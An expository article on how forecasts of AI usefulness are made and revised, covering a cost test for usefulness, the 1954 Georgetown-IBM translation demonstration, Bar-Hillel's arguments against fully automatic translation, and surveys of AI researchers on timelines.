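# How Forecasts of When AI Becomes Useful Are Made and Revised

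## What is being forecast: capability, usefulness and adoption

Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted when artificial intelligence (AI) systems would be good enough to use. Some of the predicted dates passed without a usable system, while some systems arrived earlier than predicted. Forecasters get these dates by extrapolating from a demonstration, asking experts or extending a measured trend. Much of the historical evidence comes from machine translation, the use of computers to translate between human languages. Every forecast depends on what "useful" means, because the same system can be useful for one purpose and useless for another.

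From 1964, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre in Tennessee, used a Georgetown University program that translated Russian scientific text into clumsy English. *Computerized Russian Translation at ORNL* (Jordan, Brown and Hutton, 1977) describes how scientists who knew the subject worked out the meaning of the raw output as they read. Staff corrected the text, or post-edited it, for publication and for some outside readers. In a 1973 survey of users at Oak Ridge and in Europe, 92.4% of 58 respondents rated the quality "good" or "acceptable", and 87% preferred a machine translation if a human one took three times as long to arrive. The sample probably left out people who had given up on the service, though the remaining users were paying for it. ALPAC, a US government advisory committee, had found the economics of most machine translation projects unfavourable, but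 Oak Ridge's costs looked quite different because it had received its program ready-made and translated only what someone had requested.

The distinction between purposes is older than the Oak Ridge service. In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1951) separated accurate translation of scientific, financial and diplomatic texts from fast, rough scanning of foreign newspapers and journals. He thought machines would not translate with high accuracy without human help for the foreseeable future. He also complained that this had so discouraged people that they overlooked the worthwhile aims that remained after "a lowering of the target". US health law still makes a similar distinction. A clinic might use machine translation without review for a notice about parking, but the same software can require review for other texts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations'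 *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the text current to July 2026, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or benefits, when accuracy is essential, or when the source is complex, non-literal or technical.

### Five events under one date

"AI will do this by 2030" can refer to at least five events. The first is a demonstration, in which a system does the task at least once, often on material that its makers picked. The second is a benchmark score, which is a result on a fixed set of tasks under a stated scoring rule. Both are evidence of capability, meaning what a system can do under stated test conditions. The third is usefulness, which means the system is worth using for a given task after counting the time and money spent running, checking and correcting it. The fourth is adoption,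 measured as the share of people, firms or tasks that use the system. The fifth is a visible effect on the economy, such as faster growth in output per hour of work. These events usually happen in this order, but they don't have to, since a firm can adopt a tool that wastes its employees' time.

Other writers divide the sequence differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025) separates the invention of methods, the development of products, the decision to adopt them and their wider spread through society. Neither scheme treats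 usefulness as a separate stage. It should be one, because a worker can have access to a capable product and still be right not to use it.

A model can be less useful than its benchmark scores suggest. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the exam tests recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, but barely tests the work of preparing a filing, where lawyers reasonably disagree about the right answer.

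Estimates of adoption also depend on the unit of measurement. Surveys found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, and its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Use can also lag behind capability. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) found little use of Anthropic's model Claude on 79% of the tasks where they predicted substantial time savings.

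Economists at the US Federal Reserve distinguish AI adoption from its economic effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and the effect on aggregate productivity so far appears small. An effect may appear in one industry first. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The timing alone does not show that AI caused this growth, and Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent pickup in national productivity mostly to factors that predate AI's spread.

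Two forecasters with different dates may therefore both be right. Sarma and colleagues imagine a computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at human level, by 2030, and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045. A similar gap appears within a single 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap may reflect the wording of the questions as well as an expected wait between capability and deployment, because answers to such surveys shift a good deal with wording.

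### A working test of usefulness

A simple comparison of costs makes usefulness definite enough to forecast. A system is worth using for a task when

c + v + (1 − p)r < h

Here c is the cost of running the system once, v the cost of checking its output, p the share of attempts that succeed, r the cost of repairing a failure, and h the cost of doing the task by hand. All costs must be in the same unit, such as minutes or dollars. Every attempt incurs c and v. A share 1 − p of attempts fails, and each failure adds r. The left side is thus the average cost of getting an acceptable result with the system's help. The test assumes that checking catches every failure.

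Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand (h = 60). The system costs nothing to run (c = 0) and succeeds half the time (p = 0.5), and when it fails, the worker has to redo the whole task by hand (r = 60). If checking takes 10 minutes, the total is 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes, and the system is useful. If checking takes 35 minutes, the total is 65 minutes, and the worker does better without the system, even though its capability is the same.

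With these numbers, the system saves time on average whenever p is greater than v/60. The success rate it needs is about 17% with the quick check and 58% with the slow one. Each of these rates is a usefulness threshold, the level of a measured quantity at which a forecaster says the system becomes useful. If checking alone takes as long as doing the work, no success rate is high enough.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied almost the same calculation to real tasks in *GDPval*. They collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had other experts compare the models' work with a professional's. They then estimated the time a worker would need to try the model, review the result and, if it fell short, do the whole task by hand. In the terms above, r equals h, and p is the share of comparisons that the model won.

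| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, model time only | Speed-up with review, one try | Speed-up with review, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A figure below 1 means that the worker loses time. GPT-4o produced drafts 327 times faster than a professional, but using it would still have slowed the professional down. Asking for another draft increased the loss, because each new draft needed another review and seven in eight weren't good enough. These models are now old, so the table is more useful as an example of the calculation than as a guide to current systems.

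*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the figures needed to rebuild the GPT-5 row. The average task takes 404 minutes by hand, while the model takes about 4.5 minutes and review takes 109. The total time with the model is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than working by hand.

That estimate probably understates how much the model helps. A draft that loses to a professional's may still be usable, and when graders looked again at GPT-5's losing drafts, they most often labelled them "acceptable but subpar". Lijo therefore lets repair time range from nothing to a full redo, and gets a speed-up between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper figure is h/(c + v), and even a perfect model could not exceed it at GPT-5's speed while an expert spends 109 minutes on review. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time someone would normally spend reviewing the professional's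 work, which favours the professional, and the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which favours the model.

### When checking misses failures

Checkers do miss errors, and the simple test then counts repairs that never happen. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes the probability φ that a worker detects an error. In the notation used here, the cost of the assisted work becomes c + v + (1 − p)φr. This equals the left side of the test when φ is 1 and falls as φ falls, so worse checking makes assisted work look less costly.

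Suppose that the ten-minute check in the example catches only 80% of failures. The average time drops from 40 minutes to 34, but one result in ten now goes out wrong, and the average leaves out the time needed to fix those errors later. Compared with work by hand, the system saves 26 minutes per task and lets through an average of 0.1 failures. It therefore saves time overall only if a missed failure takes less than 260 minutes to fix (assuming that work by hand has no errors of its own). Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost and calculates it for an experiment with management consultants, on a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with the model and some guidance on prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time, while those without it took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Using the model saved time overall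 only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

The person who saves the 26 minutes is often not the person harmed by the mistake. Huang and colleagues show that a worker who is poor at spotting errors can gain by handing work to an AI system while the employer loses, even if everyone acts rationally. Anyone forecasting usefulness therefore has to decide whose losses to count.

### When the alternative is no translation

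The test also depends on what would happen without the system. Locke (1975), in *Machine Translation*, held that the technology was justified only if "better, faster, or cheaper than human translation". That rule is sensible for a contract or a published paper, but it fits badly with gisting, which means reading a rough translation just to learn what a text is about, because most texts read this way would never have gone to a human translator.

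In that case h drops out, and the system is worth using when c + v is less than p × b, where b is the value to the reader of knowing roughly what the text says and v is now the time it takes to read the output. A chemist who spends ten minutes on a rough version of a Russian paper, and gets what she needs half the time, benefits if the answer is worth more than twenty minutes to her. The same program might fail the earlier test badly if she wanted a text to publish, since someone would have to check every line. She still needs to notice when the output is nonsense. According to the 1973 survey, familiarity with the subject was of primary importance for understanding the translations. A patient reading a consent form usually lacks that familiarity.

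Oak Ridge also had an intermediate case, in which human translation was available but slow. François Kertesz, who kept the service going there, wrote in 1964 that only the user could judge whether awkward prose now was better than waiting "days or weeks". h should include that wait. Church and Hovy (1993) concluded in *Good applications for crummy Machine Translation* that finding a more suitable application might matter more than improving the system.

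A prediction about capability therefore supplies only p, and the date when a system becomes useful can change even if p does not. Bar-Hillel expected human labour to become more expensive and computing cheaper, which would bring that date closer even if the translations did not improve.

### What a forecast of a date consists of

A complete forecast gives a probability distribution over the possible dates. A forecaster in December 2026 might put a 10% chance on an event happening by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 80% by the end of 2045, leaving 20% for later or never. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, here the end of 2032. The lead time is the interval between the day of the forecast and the date it names, here six years for the median. Headlines often give only the median, which leaves out how uncertain the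 forecaster is. Someone else with the same median might be nearly certain that the event will fall between 2031 and 2034, and a hospital planning its translation budget would want to know which of the two forecasts it was using.

A forecast's date and its lead time also change by different amounts between surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date researchers gave for HLMI was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date moved 13 years earlier, but the lead time fell by 14 years, from 38 to 24, because a year had passed.

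A forecast also needs a resolution criterion, the written rule that decides whether it came true. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that is decided by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters there gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040, but the Knight First Amendment Institute essay dismisses the definition as too diluted to reveal much about AI's effects. Sarma and colleagues add that narrow, checkable targets are easier to reach and so probably make the forecast dates on such sites earlier. A criterion for usefulness would have to be longer. For clinic documents, it might require that machine translation plus review by a qualified translator take less total time than translation by hand, with no more errors in a blind audit. Such a test is harder to run than an exam, which helps explain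 why forecasters so often use exams instead.

Three more terms recur in this field. A superforecaster is someone with one of the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments, where most questions had much shorter lead times than those about advanced AI. A baseline is what a new system is compared with, such as a professional translator or no translation at all. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. The choice of reference class can determine the forecast. Factory electrification, where productivity gains trailed adoption by two to four decades, suggests a much later date than ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months, but the electrification figure dates an economic effect and the ChatGPT figure only adoption.

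## Forecasting from a demonstration: machine translation from 1949 to 1960

Research on machine translation grew quickly after Weaver (1949), a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, suggested in the memorandum *Translation* that a computer might treat a Russian article as English written in code. He also proposed a way to deal with words that have several meanings. Someone who sees only the word "fast" cannot tell whether it means "rapid" or "motionless", but can decide after seeing N words on either side, if N is large enough. Weaver expected N to be small in technical writing. He thought "perfect" translation was almost surely unattainable, but that a process with a known rate of error was almost surely attainable. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already told him that the idea was premature, because the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague. Weaver's memorandum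 gave no date for when machine translation would work. Forecasts with dates appeared five years later, after reporters had watched a computer translate.

### The demonstration of 7 January 1954

Léon Dostert, who directed Georgetown University's Institute of Languages and Linguistics, went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic. He came away convinced that the field needed a small working experiment more than theory. *The first public demonstration of machine translation* (Hutchins, 2006) reports that all earlier work had been theoretical or had used paper and punched cards to simulate a program. Dostert persuaded IBM to lend its 701 computer. Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist, wrote the rules, and the IBM mathematician Peter Sheridan programmed them.

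The dictionary had 250 Russian entries, some whole words and others stems or endings. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three numerical codes. One code determined which of six rules the program applied to the entry, and the program checked the others when applying the rules of neighbouring entries. One rule swapped two words, and another copied the first English equivalent. The other four chose between two equivalents based on a code on a nearby entry, and one of these could also change the word order.

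Reporters liked a sentence from geometry, *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. An operator who knew no Russian punched it onto cards, and the program looked up each word, splitting it into stem and ending where necessary. It then worked from left to right:

1. *Vyelyichyina* had one equivalent, so the program copied "magnitude".
2. The stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle". Its code sent the program to the next entry, the ending *-a*, which carried the code for the second choice, "angle".
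3. The ending *-a* had a rule of its own. The program looked for a certain code on the entry before it, did not find it, and so put "of" in front of "angle".
4. *Opryedyelyayetsya* was in the dictionary as a whole word, "is determined".
5. The stem *otnoshyenyi-* offered "relation" or "the relation". A code on the ending of the following word selected "the relation", and the stem's own ending put "by" in front.
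6. After producing "of length" and "of arc" in the same way, the program reached *k*, which could mean "to" or "for". A code on the stem for "radius" selected "to".

The printer produced "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius". A sentence took six or seven seconds.

The program did carry out these steps, but the linguists had fitted the codes to the sentences. IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release for the event, describes how the linguists wrote the Russian sentences first and then placed the codes so that the right English would come out. The dictionary contained only the words those sentences needed. Most of the sentences were short statements about chemistry, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal". There were no negative sentences, questions or subordinate clauses.

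The verb *yavlyayetsya* shows how narrow the coding was. The dictionary gave it two meanings, "appears" and "constitutes", and the program chose between them by checking a code on the word before. "Vladimir" carried the code for "appears", because in the sample Vladimir appears for work late in the morning. The program would also have chosen "appears" in a sentence saying that Vladimir constitutes an important factor in something. In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, the program used what Hutchins calls "a bit of trickery", choosing the meaning from the code on "compounds" although the subject of the verb is "science".

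### "Five, perhaps three years"

IBM told reporters that the machine had translated more than sixty sentences smoothly, and called the result "an unqualified success" and the event a "scientific sample". Dostert compared it to Kitty Hawk, where the Wright brothers made their first powered flights. Newspapers generally reported the 250 words and six rules, but few explained how the program worked, so most readers could not have known that the codes were devised after the sentences. The *New York Times* reported no foreseeable limit to the number of words the device could store, but the *Globe and Mail* (1954) reported that the 701 could "learn" only about 500 words, and that further work would need another machine.

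Dostert forecast that "five, perhaps three years hence", the electronic conversion of meaning between languages "may well be an accomplished fact" in "important functional areas of several languages". That meant between January 1957 and January 1959. He stressed that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. He expected separate dictionaries for each technical field to come first. Accurate translation of everyday language would follow as experience grew, but he gave no date for it.

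Later accounts often drop these limits. The website History of Information says some participants claimed that machine translation would be "a solved problem" within three to five years. Hutchins quotes the forecast in full but introduces it as optimism about systems "capable of translating almost everything".

Ubell (1954), in *It's all done by machine*, reported that Dostert also expected automatic readers of printed text in three to five years, and that Cuthbert Hurd of IBM gave the same period for a special-purpose translating computer. A practical service needed the print reader as well as the translation program, because typing Russian onto cards was slow and expensive. In 1959, a reliable reader was still about five years away by the best estimates.

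Dostert did not specify how good the output had to be, or whether a human could correct it, but the forecast missed on any reasonable reading. His *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research* (1957), written when the earlier date arrived, described the field as "barely past the threshold" of its investigation. The later date passed without even a partly automated translation centre in operation. A Georgetown system went into use at Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, in 1963, and the Oak Ridge service followed in 1964. If rough translation of scientific Russian counts as one "important functional area", that part of the forecast came true about five years late.

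Part of the delay came from a lack of funding. Georgetown's research continued on a very small scale until 1956, when a government grant allowed the project to grow to more than twenty researchers. Five years from the grant would have been 1961, only two years before the Euratom installation. Dostert may have assumed that funding would come immediately, but he did not make his forecast conditional on it.

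### From a working sample to a date

Dostert never explained how he got his date, but his figures suggest the reasoning. The program had translated its sample correctly, and a useful system would need more words and rules, so he could estimate how long the work would take from how many more were needed. This inference is sound only if the sample resembles the text people want translated, the effort grows no faster than the vocabulary, and the remaining problems are of the same kind as those already solved.

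The order of work shows that the sample did not resemble ordinary text. Success on sentences that the linguists had written and coded themselves was evidence that the computer could follow the rules, which was worth knowing in 1954, but it was very weak evidence that the program could translate a new sentence from a Russian journal. Hutchins thinks a larger dictionary would have let the program handle other chemistry sentences built on the same patterns, but that the general sentences depended on codes made for the demonstration.

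A later Georgetown demonstration came closer to a proper test. One of the university's groups claimed to have fully automatic, high-quality translation of Russian chemistry, and demonstrated it mostly on text it had already analysed. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) relied on an informant who had compared the output with the Russian. Based on this comparison, he reported that the translation of text the group had only partly prepared was far from high quality, was sometimes ungrammatical, and contained one or two serious errors. He proposed checking such claims by having an outside body choose a large and varied set of texts and compare the results with a qualified translator's, or by publishing the whole program.

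Dostert told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which was more optimistic than scaling up the demonstration in proportion. His estimate assumed 80 times the vocabulary with only about 17 times the rules. At the original ratio, 20,000 words would have needed 480 rules. By 1957 Georgetown's analysis of Russian noun and verb endings alone had taken some 500 program statements. A statement is a smaller unit than a rule, so the counts are not directly comparable, but those statements covered only one part of the grammar.

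The design made the vocabulary hard to expand. A single code on a noun determined the meaning of whichever ambiguous word came next, so it had to be right for every ambiguous word that might follow. The linguists could arrange this by hand for 250 entries, but each new word added more possible neighbours, and each new meaning broke the limit of two equivalents per entry. Hutchins writes that the Georgetown group examined the coding for a few months and gave it up. Dostert's account differs slightly, since in 1957 he still had several people extending the 1954 technique, though in competition with other methods.

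A demonstration of similar size can be better evidence if its program can be extended. In 1956 a Moscow institute showed an English–Russian program with 952 English words. It too chose translations by checking nearby words, but it recorded whether each word was a noun, verb or adjective and kept the dictionary separate from the grammar. According to Hutchins, its makers could readily extend it to other subjects. A forecaster comparing the two demonstrations would have learned more from this difference in design than from the number of sentences translated.

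The assumption that failed most badly was that the remaining problems resembled the solved ones. Bar-Hillel thought researchers had solved many problems, "but just the simplest ones". He gave the example of a twenty-word Russian sentence that starts with tens of thousands of possible English renderings. Suppose a program settles sixteen words and leaves four with three choices each. Only 81 renderings remain, so the program has eliminated more than 99% of the possibilities and the job looks nearly finished. But the four remaining words may be the ones that the program's methods cannot settle. Borrowing a phrase from other researchers, Bar-Hillel called this mistake the "80% fallacy". People expect the last fifth of a problem to take a quarter of the effort already spent, but it takes many times that effort.

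### Bar-Hillel's forecasts

In 1951, the philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel took the first research post in machine translation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1953, before the Georgetown demonstration, he repeated his doubt that accurate translation without human help was near. He said it would need storage for trillions of bits, programs that improved by learning, or a combination of the two.

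He was much more hopeful about people and machines working together, and expected "substantial achievements" within a decade. There were plenty of English-speaking chemists, but few read Russian well. A machine could look up the words, and a chemist could turn the result into a proper translation. He gave the example of a German sentence about microscopes, for which a mechanical dictionary would offer some 50,000 combinations of English words, not counting the prepositions. He still expected most readers to get roughly the right meaning, because they would see at once which combinations made sense.

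By the end of the decade Bar-Hillel was more pessimistic about full automation and more specific about the reason. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), he rejected claims that fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) was attainable "within five years or so". In his 1960 survey he called it unattainable "altogether". He is more cautious in places in the appendix that contains his argument, where he rules out FAHQT only for "the foreseeable future". The difference matters for judging his forecast, because the cautious version was right for decades, while the strong one depends on what any future program could do.

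### "The box was in the pen"

The argument, in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), rests on a very simple story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The box was in the pen, and John was very happy. Bar-Hillel assumes that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. His reasoning goes as follows:

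1. A qualified translator immediately understands that the box is in a playpen. Most languages have different words for the two kinds of pen, so the translation has to get this right.
2. What settles the meaning is knowledge of sizes. A toy box fits inside a playpen and does not fit inside a writing pen. The story never mentions this.
3. No existing program or dictionary gives a computer that knowledge.
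4. No imaginable program could give it the knowledge in general, because that would require a "universal encyclopedia".
5. Sentences of this kind turn up at least occasionally in the texts that people want translated.
6. A machine that works alone will therefore sometimes fail where a translator would not, and any service promising a translator's quality needs a human editor.

The point about sizes was an objection to Weaver's window of N words. A longer passage helps someone who already knows about boxes and pens, but it may never state their relative sizes. Noticing which words tend to occur together is not enough either. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" interprets "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but misinterprets "The inkstand was in the pen".

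Colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine the knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People work these facts out when they need them instead of storing them. He accepted that a machine might make the same inferences, but he had seen no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

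That reply does not fully support his conclusion. The lack of any serious proposal in 1960 was a good reason to expect no such system soon, but it did not show that nobody would ever find one. The chairs example even suggests a solution, since a machine that can infer facts does not have to store infinitely many.

Occasional failures also do not establish that a machine translation needs an editor. Bar-Hillel did not know how common such sentences were, and admitted that a whole scientific article might contain none. His stated standard was the average work of a qualified translator, who makes mistakes too. By that standard, a machine could occasionally get "pen" wrong and still match a translator overall if it made fewer mistakes elsewhere.

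### What later systems overturned

The fourth premise, that no program could have the necessary knowledge, turned out to be false. Large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, now interpret "pen" as a playpen. The original sentence has become a poor test because textbooks have reprinted it for decades, but the models also handle newly written sentences of the same type. Nobody had to write the universal encyclopedia, because the models learned enough about the sizes of ordinary things during training to use that knowledge when translating.

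Bar-Hillel's claim that the passage alone does not contain the answer still holds, since the models apply knowledge from other texts to the story about John. His 1953 forecast, which named the conditions for success, has also held up. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, and it gets its abilities by learning. In 1960 he repeated that machines unable to learn would never consistently produce high-quality translations. But he did not expect machines to meet that condition soon, and in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) he called speculation about learning machines premature at best.

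His practical advice has a mixed record. He advised developers who could not achieve both full automation and high quality to give up some automation and leave the difficult choices to a human editor. People still handle texts this way when mistakes could have serious consequences, as under the US health rule on critical documents. He also warned that smooth output would hide mistakes from readers, the problem of missed failures described earlier. But he wanted programs to show the editor several possible translations and never choose one merely because it was the most frequent. Later developers did nearly the opposite, building systems that choose words by probabilities learned from data.

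His forecast for human–machine work was too optimistic in the short run. In 1960 he thought there was a serious chance that commercial centres combining machines and human editors could be set up with the computers that would be available within a few years. Two years later he judged that no such combination was economically feasible, or likely to become so soon without much more work on how to divide the labour.

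In the same article he worked out why an impressive demonstration might still be useless. A translator needs up to two hours for a page of Russian science, and a machine about a minute. If a hundred scientists read the page, and the machine's version takes each of them twelve minutes instead of six, they spend ten extra hours in total to save the translator two. At that rate the machine saves time only if fewer than twenty people read the page. According to one report he cited, a machine translation took four times as long to read as a human one, which would lower the limit to six readers. Oak Ridge translated only on request, so many of its translations probably had few enough readers for the machine to save time.

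## Forecasting by asking experts

Dostert and Bar-Hillel both knew a great deal about machine translation, but they disagreed about how soon it would work, and a newspaper reader in the 1950s had no good way to choose between them. Later researchers have tried to avoid this problem by asking many experts and combining their answers, so that no one person's hopes have much influence on the result. The combined date still depends on who answers and how the researchers ask the question.

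### Ninety-five published predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a collection of 257 previously published predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

The predictions took many forms, so Armstrong and Sotala reduced each one to a single year. They used the midpoint of a range. If someone gave the year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, they used that year, and if a source reported several experts' views, they used the median expert's. They had to use judgement for some statements, such as "within thirty years", which could mean any time in the next thirty years, with a midpoint of fifteen, or about thirty years from now.

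"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" reported that more than a third of the predictions named a date 15 to 25 years ahead, and that experts' predictions looked much like non-experts'. Both results became well known. The first seemed to confirm the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, and the second seemed to show that experts knew no more about the date than anyone else.

The second result came from a spreadsheet mistake. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, explained it in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). The published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each predictor arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. An expert who had built a model would have counted as a non-expert, and a non-expert who relied on experts could have counted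 as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, so their comparison is not evidence for or against the value of expertise.

The clustering does not depend on that column, but it is weaker than the joke suggests. Nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the 15-to-25-year range, and taking midpoints can create a cluster, since "between 10 and 30 years" becomes 20. People who publish predictions are also unusual, because someone who thinks human-level AI is two centuries away has little reason to write about it. AI Impacts reanalysed the collection and found that these predictors gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys.

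### Who answers a survey

A survey avoids part of this problem by asking everyone on a list the same question. An early example, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), found that the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts has run the longest series, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in October 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024.

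AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the organisers of the October 2023 round listed the people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and found email addresses for 92% of them. They offered each person $50. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 15% answered at least one question.

The 85% who did not respond might have given different dates. Sarma and colleagues warn that researchers who are optimistic about the field may be more likely to take part in such surveys. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as everyone contacted. AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was, but that is a different question from when AI will arrive. Background did affect the dates, with respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expecting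 HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

### From three answers to one date

No respondent to the 2023 survey had to name 2047, the published date for HLMI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, calculated it in four steps:

1. They asked a random half of the respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. This is the fixed-probabilities format. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years, which is the fixed-years format. Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability.
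2. They fitted a curve to each person's three points. The curve, F(t), gives the probability that the person would assign to HLMI arriving by year t. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and can have a long tail of late dates.
3. They averaged the curves of all n respondents year by year: A(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.
4. They found the year in which A(t) reached 50%.

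The format of the question had a large effect. The combined curve reached 50% after 17 years when the question fixed the probabilities, and after 34 years when it fixed the years. The same pattern appeared in earlier rounds and in questions about particular jobs. Asked about retail sales staff in the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so their 2047 estimate gives equal weight to the groups that answered in each format.

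### How much the statistics matter

The software developer Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) to find out which of these steps affect the result. The choice of curve mattered very little. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's answers exactly but usually not all three. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which cut the chance of a later arrival from one in ten to about one in five thousand. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor. But when he substituted curves he had designed to pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly moved.

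How an analyst combines people's answers matters more. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer for when HLMI would be 50% likely was 20 years, while the mean was 1,310. The analyst can instead take the mean or median of the probabilities for each year.

Suppose three people give HLMI a 5%, 20% and 95% chance of arriving by 2050. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%. For arrival by 2100, they give 20%, 90% and 100%, so the mean is 70% and the median is 90%. The optimist pulls the mean up in the early years and the sceptic pulls it down later, so the median makes the group look more certain about when HLMI will arrive. In the survey, switching from the mean to the median moved the dates by which HLMI had a 20% or 80% chance of arriving much more than the date for a 50% chance. Adamczewski prefers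 the median, but says he has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

His largest change was to merge the answers about HLMI with those about the full automation of labour, which Grace and colleagues had reported separately. The first two rows below use their method and the third uses his.

| Question | Combined by | 20% likely | 50% likely | 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
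| All occupations | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 in the second row is Adamczewski's figure; Grace and colleagues published 2116. Almost all of the difference between 2047 and 2073 comes from including the second question. Adamczewski merged the two questions because readers were choosing between them. He found seven articles that cited either date from the 2023 survey; six gave only the earlier date, and one gave both.

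A single date also hides how much the respondents disagreed. In the merged data, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, while another quarter gave more than 60%. On the occupations question alone, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed two large groups, near zero and near 100%. A median date of around 2110 falls between these groups and reflects the views of few people in either. The narrow band around the combined curve in the published charts shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, though some readers may take it for the range of expert opinion.

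### All tasks or all occupations

The 69-year gap between the published dates is hard to explain because the two questions are similar. The HLMI question is about every task, and the other is about when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". An occupation is a collection of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task, so machines that could do every task should already be able to do every occupation. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier.

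Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to face this contradiction. The HLMI date comes from 1,714 responses and the occupations date from 774. The gap is probably not due to chance, since a gap of more than sixty years also appeared in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest several possible ones.

The order of the questions may have affected the answers. Before giving a date for the automation of all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail sales staff and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Full automation arrives only when machines can do the last occupation, so naming a late one made respondents think about what determines the date. The HLMI date likewise depends on the hardest task, but nothing prompted respondents to think about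 which task that was. A future survey could test this explanation by leaving out the preliminary questions for a random half of respondents.

Also, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This assumption could explain a large gap only if respondents thought such a disruption fairly likely. Some may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

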